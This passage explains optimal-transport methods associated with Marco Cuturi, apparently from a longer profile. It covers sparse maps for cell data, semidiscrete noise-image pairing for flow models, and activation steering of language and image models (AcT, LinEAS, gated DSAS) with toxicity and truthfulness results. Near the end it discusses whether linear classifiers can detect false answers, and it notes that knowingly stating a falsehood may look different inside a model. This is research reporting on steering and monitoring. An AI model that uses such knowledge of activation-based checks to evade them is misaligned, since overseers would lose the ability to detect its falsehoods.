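To move a new point, the method first uses the Sinkhorn algorithm to find which target points it should be near, and with what weights. Suppose a gene has the value 5 in an untreated cell, and two equally weighted target cells have the values 4 and 7. The ordinary squared cost would move the gene's value to their average, 5.5, while the new cost with γ = 1 leaves it at 5. If the target values are 6 and 8, both above 5, the new cost moves it to their average, 7. A gene's value therefore tends to stay the same when the targets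 lie on both sides of it, and which genes change can differ from cell to cell.

The researchers tested this on five drugs and three cancer cell lines, with 34,636 genes per cell. Sparse maps could leave about 95% of the genes unchanged and still reproduce the treated population about as well as maps that changed far more of them. At low doses, sparse maps also predicted the most affected genes better. This advantage could disappear at high doses, as expected if a strong dose changes many genes.

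### Pairing noise with images

Cuturi's group at Apple has also used optimal transport to train image generators. A flow model turns random noise into an image step by step. In the usual training method, flow matching, the program draws a noise point x₀ and an image x₁, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and trains a network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ at that point. With random pairs, many lines pass close to one another, and the network learns an average of their directions. The resulting paths are curved, so following them accurately takes many small steps.

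Pairs from an optimal transport plan give straighter paths. Earlier methods matched batches of noise and images, but small batches give unreliable matches and large ones are expensive. Mousavi-Hosseini, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching with Semidiscrete Couplings*, an ICLR 2026 paper with Cuturi as senior author, avoid batches by storing one number g_k for each training image x_k. A new noise point x₀ goes to the image with the largest value of

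g_k + ⟨x₀, x_k⟩,

where the second term is the dot product. To set the numbers, the program draws noise, finds the winning image, lowers its number a little and raises the others, until all the images win equally often. This took about 12 hours on eight high-end graphics cards for 2.56 million small images, and it happens only once, before the network's training begins.

The gain is largest when the model may take only a few steps. On a set of animal faces, four steps gave an FID of 20.54 with transport pairs and 56.53 with random pairs. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. It is a squared Wasserstein distance between bell curves fitted to features of the images. With an adaptive solver, which takes as many steps as it needs, random pairs scored 1.26 and transport pairs scored between 1.18 and 1.26, depending on ε. The method therefore mainly reduces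 the computation needed to generate images, and improves the best quality only slightly.

The authors recommend setting ε to zero, which removes the entropic regularization that Cuturi had introduced to machine learning. The results hardly differ, and finding the largest value takes less computation than drawing from a weighted list of millions of images. But the authors warn that fitting the numbers could become difficult with billions of images. Another group, Kong, Tao and colleagues (2026), also pairs noise and data by semidiscrete transport in *AlignFlow*, a paper for the same conference.

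## Steering generative models by transporting activations

Cuturi came to activation steering through colleagues who were already working on it. At ICML in July 2024, Xavier Suau and others at Apple presented AURA, which makes language models less toxic by turning down the activations that best distinguish toxic sentences from harmless ones. That October, *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas et al., 2024) introduced Activation Transport (AcT). Its seven authors included Cuturi and Michal Klein, who had written about sparse transport maps together the year before. Pau Rodríguez is the first author and Suau the last, and the published version lists them as equal contributors. Judging from their earlier papers, Cuturi and Klein probably brought the transport theory and the others the experience with steering.

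### Fitting a line to each activation

Linear-AcT, the main version of the method, fits one small map for each activation it alters. To make a model less toxic, a program runs a few hundred toxic texts and as many harmless ones through it and records the activations. An activation has a separate value at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the program takes the average over each text. For each activation, it then sorts the source (toxic) and target (harmless) values, pairs them off in order and fits a straight line,

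T(a) = ωa + β,

by least squares. If a_(i) and b_(i) are the i-th smallest source and target values, and m_a and m_b are the two means, the best line has

ω = Σ_i (a_(i) − m_a)(b_(i) − m_b) / Σ_i (a_(i) − m_a)² and β = m_b − ω m_a.

For source values of 1, 2 and 3 and target values of 4, 6 and 8, ω is 4/2 = 2 and β is 6 − 4 = 2, which gives the map 2a + 2 from the example with the grains. The preprint misprints the formula for ω, with the target values in the denominator. That formula would give a slope of 0.5 and send the three source values to 5.5, 6 and 6.5 instead of 4, 6 and 8. The conference version (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) has the correct formula.

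Most earlier steering methods turn out to be cruder maps of the same form. Many add a fixed number to an activation. ActAdd takes that number from a single pair of contrasting prompts, CAA from the difference between two means, and ITI-C from a linear classifier trained to tell the two sets of texts apart. AURA multiplies the activation by a number below 1 and adds nothing. A 2022 method by Suau and colleagues, Det-zero, replaces the activation with the target mean. Three of these rules are easy to compare on the same numbers:

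| Method | Rule | 1, 2, 3 become |
|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | replace with the target mean | 6, 6, 6 |
| Mean shift (CAA) | add the difference in means | 5, 6, 7 |
| Linear-AcT | 2a + 2 | 4, 6, 8 |

The mean shift matches the centre of the target distribution but not its spread. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that such errors matter because they can push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. In Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, the activations for toxic and harmless sentences differ in spread.

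The steering strength λ sets how far each value moves:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 0 the value stays the same, and at λ = 1 it moves all the way to its target. At λ = 0.5, the values 1, 2 and 3 move to 2.5, 4 and 5.5, which form the barycenter. The earlier methods also have a strength setting, but it multiplies the added number and has no natural upper limit, so users have to search for a good setting for each model and task.

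Altering one layer changes what the next layer receives. The program therefore fits the first layer's maps, runs the texts again with those maps in place, then fits the second layer's, and so on. Finally, it can merge all the maps into neighbouring linear layers, so steering adds no computation when the model runs.

### What the simplifications leave out

A straight line cannot match every set of target values. If the targets were 4, 5 and 9, the best line would be 2.5a + 1, which would send the source values 1, 2 and 3 to 3.5, 6 and 8.5. Cuturi and his co-authors consider lines adequate because most activations they looked at had distributions with a single peak.

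Fitting each activation separately is a bigger simplification. Suppose two activations have the values (1, 1) in one source text and (3, 3) in another, while the target texts have (4, 8) and (8, 4). The fitted map is 2a + 2 for both activations, so the steered values are (4, 4) and (8, 8). Each activation has the right set of values, but neither combination occurs in the target texts. A map for all the activations together could avoid this, but Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, a web article about the paper, explains that fitting one would take too much data and running it would slow the model down.

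With only a few hundred texts, the fit is also unreliable at the extremes. To remove a behaviour, Linear-AcT therefore changes only values within the range of the source sample. In the example, an activation of 3 moves to 8, while one of 3.1 stays at 3.1. This avoids extrapolating beyond the sample but creates a jump at the edge of the range. To add a concept, the method moves every value.

### Results on language models

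Rodríguez and colleagues tested AcT on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, two small open models from 2024. In the toxicity test, each model continued 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic language, and an automatic classifier judged the continuations. The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, to see whether steering damaged their general ability.

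| | Gemma2-2B: toxic | Gemma2-2B: MMLU | Llama3-8B: toxic | Llama3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 53.1 | 5.80% | 65.3 |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 52.6 | 1.60% | 64.7 |
| Mean shift | 0.54% | 51.6 | 1.38% | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 51.3 | 1.35% | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on one model and 4.3 on the other, and lowered their MMLU scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points. The mean shift did as well, within the variation between runs. Matching the spread of the activations, transport theory's main addition, made no measurable difference here. The mean shift in this test was also applied layer by layer, which may explain some of its lead over ITI-C.

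The toxicity classifier may also overstate how much all the methods reduce toxicity. When the researchers used another language model to judge the same kind of output, it classified 13.4% of Gemma's unsteered continuations as toxic and 4.1% of those steered with Linear-AcT, a reduction that is still large but only about threefold.

Matching the spread mattered more when the aim was to make a model write about a chosen concept. For each of seven concepts, the researchers fitted maps from 700 sentences on other subjects to 700 that contained the concept, then had Gemma2-2B generate text at different strengths. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, which is full transport, where 87% of sentences contained the concept, as judged by a language model. At higher strengths, the concept appeared less often and the text quickly got worse. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5 times its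 fitted size. ITI-C did about as well as Linear-AcT, but at a multiplier of about 5, whereas its best multipliers for toxicity were 8 and 3. Linear-AcT is more practical because full transport is a good default, so users have less to tune. They still have to choose which layers to steer, and the paper reports each method's results for its best type of layer.

Truthfulness was harder to improve. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. In its MC1 version, the model must pick the one true answer from a list. In Apple's table, Linear-AcT raised accuracy from 21.05% to 26.00% on Gemma2-2B and from 25.46% to 33.22% on Llama3-8B. Those are gains of about 5 and 8 percentage points, though Apple describes them as "4.9x and 7.5x". On the same two models, the mean shift reached 25.07% and 32.88%, and ITI-C reached 24.53% and 30.11%.

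### Images and the pink elephant

The same method works on image generators without modification. To induce a style, Rodríguez and colleagues used 2,048 image captions as the source texts and the same captions with style words added as the target. On Stable Diffusion XL, full-strength steering raised the share of images in which a classifier detected the style from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Lower strengths gave a milder version of the style, which is difficult to get by rewording a prompt.

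Image generators also handle negation badly. If a prompt asks for a plate of food without a pink elephant, the model may well draw the elephant. The researchers fitted maps from captions that mentioned a pink elephant to the same captions without it, and the elephant gradually disappeared as they steered more strongly. ITI-C could remove unwanted objects only by steering so strongly that the rest of the picture was lost too.

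### LinEAS: training all the layers together

Linear-AcT fits each layer's maps to match the target at that layer, without accounting for their effect on later layers. Its successor, LinEAS, which the team presented at NeurIPS in 2025, keeps the linear maps but trains them all together. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues argue in *LinEAS* that the layer-by-layer approach causes unintended shifts when a steered model is given new inputs.

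The training program passes source texts through the steered network and target texts through the original one. For each activation, it sorts the n values from each side, giving u_(1), …, u_(n) for the steered texts and b_(1), …, b_(n) for the target texts, and computes

(1/n) Σ_i (u_(i) − b_(i))².

This is the squared Wasserstein distance on a line. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the mean shift leaves a distance of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and the map 2a + 2 reduces it to zero. The loss is the sum of these distances over all the activations in all the steered layers, and training adjusts every slope and intercept together to lower it. A change in an early layer that increases the distances in a later one adds to the loss, so training discourages it.

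In the example with two activations, the loss at that layer would still be zero, because it too compares one activation at a time. The mismatch might show up in a later layer that combines the two. Sums of one-dimensional distances gave better results in practice than comparing whole sets of activations with a Sinkhorn divergence, which Cuturi helped to invent, according to *LinEAS* as restated in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026). One likely reason is that LinEAS needs only 32 texts on each side, far too few to estimate a distance in thousands of dimensions. The texts also don't have to come in pairs, so nobody has to write a polite version of each toxic sentence.

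*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper, compares the two methods when both have 32 texts per side. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, first on the prompts from the AcT tests and then on TET, a harder set.

| | Gemma2-2B | Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.00 / 13.39 | 3.00 / 23.09 | 4.30 / 18.62 |
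| Linear-AcT | 1.60 / 7.76 | 1.50 / 13.88 | 2.23 / 11.08 |
| LinEAS | 0.73 / 4.02 | 1.07 / 12.70 | 2.30 / 12.09 |

LinEAS left about half as much toxicity as Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, slightly less on Qwen-1.5B, and did no better on DeepSeek-7B. The comparison on Gemma is not quite even, because LinEAS was applied to different layers and had twice as many adjustable parameters. Neither method lowered MMLU scores by more than about a point. LinEAS took a little over nine minutes to train, and Linear-AcT took 16 seconds. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning took 99 minutes and reduced toxicity on Gemma to 0.83% and 3.47%, but it had the advantage of training on the same classifier that later scored it.

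Training the layers together also makes it possible to learn which activations to leave unchanged. As in Cuturi's work on cells, the training can include a penalty for each activation changed. On Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of the activations reduced toxicity about as much as changing them all, and the model scored slightly higher on MMLU.

The early version also tested whether two separately trained interventions could work together. The researchers combined maps for pairs of concepts, such as elephant and football, and asked Gemma2-2B to continue "Once upon a time". Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of texts with Linear-AcT and 19% with LinEAS. Asking for both in the prompt worked 17% of the time, so LinEAS did only slightly better than prompting.

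Ten people compared 100 sets of images and chose the image in each set that best combined the prompt and the style while staying close to the original. They preferred LinEAS 63% of the time, Linear-AcT 24% and ITI-C 12%.

### Steering only when it is needed

AcT and LinEAS treat every input as if it came from the source texts. When used to reduce toxicity, they therefore alter a model's activations even while it answers a chemistry question, which may help explain the lost points on MMLU. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Rodríguez is also an author, but Cuturi is not.

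Their method, DSAS, adds a gate to each steered layer. The gate is a linear classifier that estimates, for each token, how much the activations resemble those from the source texts. The researchers train it on source texts and on a control set of texts that steering should leave alone. Its output h lies between 0 and 1 and decides how much of the steering to apply:

(1 − h)a + hT(a).

With the map 2a + 2, an activation of 1 moves to 3.7 if the gate's value is 0.9, but only to 1.3 if it is 0.1. In one demonstration, ordinary steering made a model mention pears whatever the prompt, while gated steering did so only when the prompt was about fruit. The gate works with several steering methods, and the researchers also trained it jointly with LinEAS. They report that adding the gate consistently improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's ability.

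The gate can only be as good as its classifier. The classifier is trained on averages over whole texts, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, but it is applied to single tokens when the model runs. It also depends on the unwanted behaviour producing similar activations in different settings.

### Is there one direction for truth?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, including Klein and Cuturi, 2025) presents evidence against a consistent direction for truthfulness across tasks. Other researchers had proposed that a linear classifier could learn to recognise from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. Such a classifier weights each activation, and the weights define a direction in the space of activations. If correct answers always lay further along the same direction, one classifier could check answers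 on any subject.

Azizian and colleagues found that the direction depends on the task. Classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer to other tasks. When the researchers limited each classifier to a few activations, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different activations. Combining several classifiers did not solve this either, probably because the activations for each task form a separate cluster.

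The result is a reason to read AcT's gains on TruthfulQA narrowly. The maps made two models better at questions about common misconceptions, but they may do little for arithmetic or for questions about a document. A DSAS gate for false answers could have the same weakness, since it is also a linear classifier. However, the study is about whether answers are correct, not whether a model is being honest. A model that repeats a misconception from its training data and one that knowingly states a falsehood are both wrong, but their activations may differ.

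### Public views on AI

Cuturi does not appear to have published his own statement on AI risk or governance. The closest is the ethics statement in the AcT paper, which he shares with six co-authors. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a method able to add or remove any concept could lead to "censorship or misinformation tools". They add that steering should not become an excuse to neglect clean training data or other alignment work during pre-training. The early version of LinEAS has only a stock sentence found in many machine learning papers, saying that the work has many potential consequences for society, none of which need highlighting.
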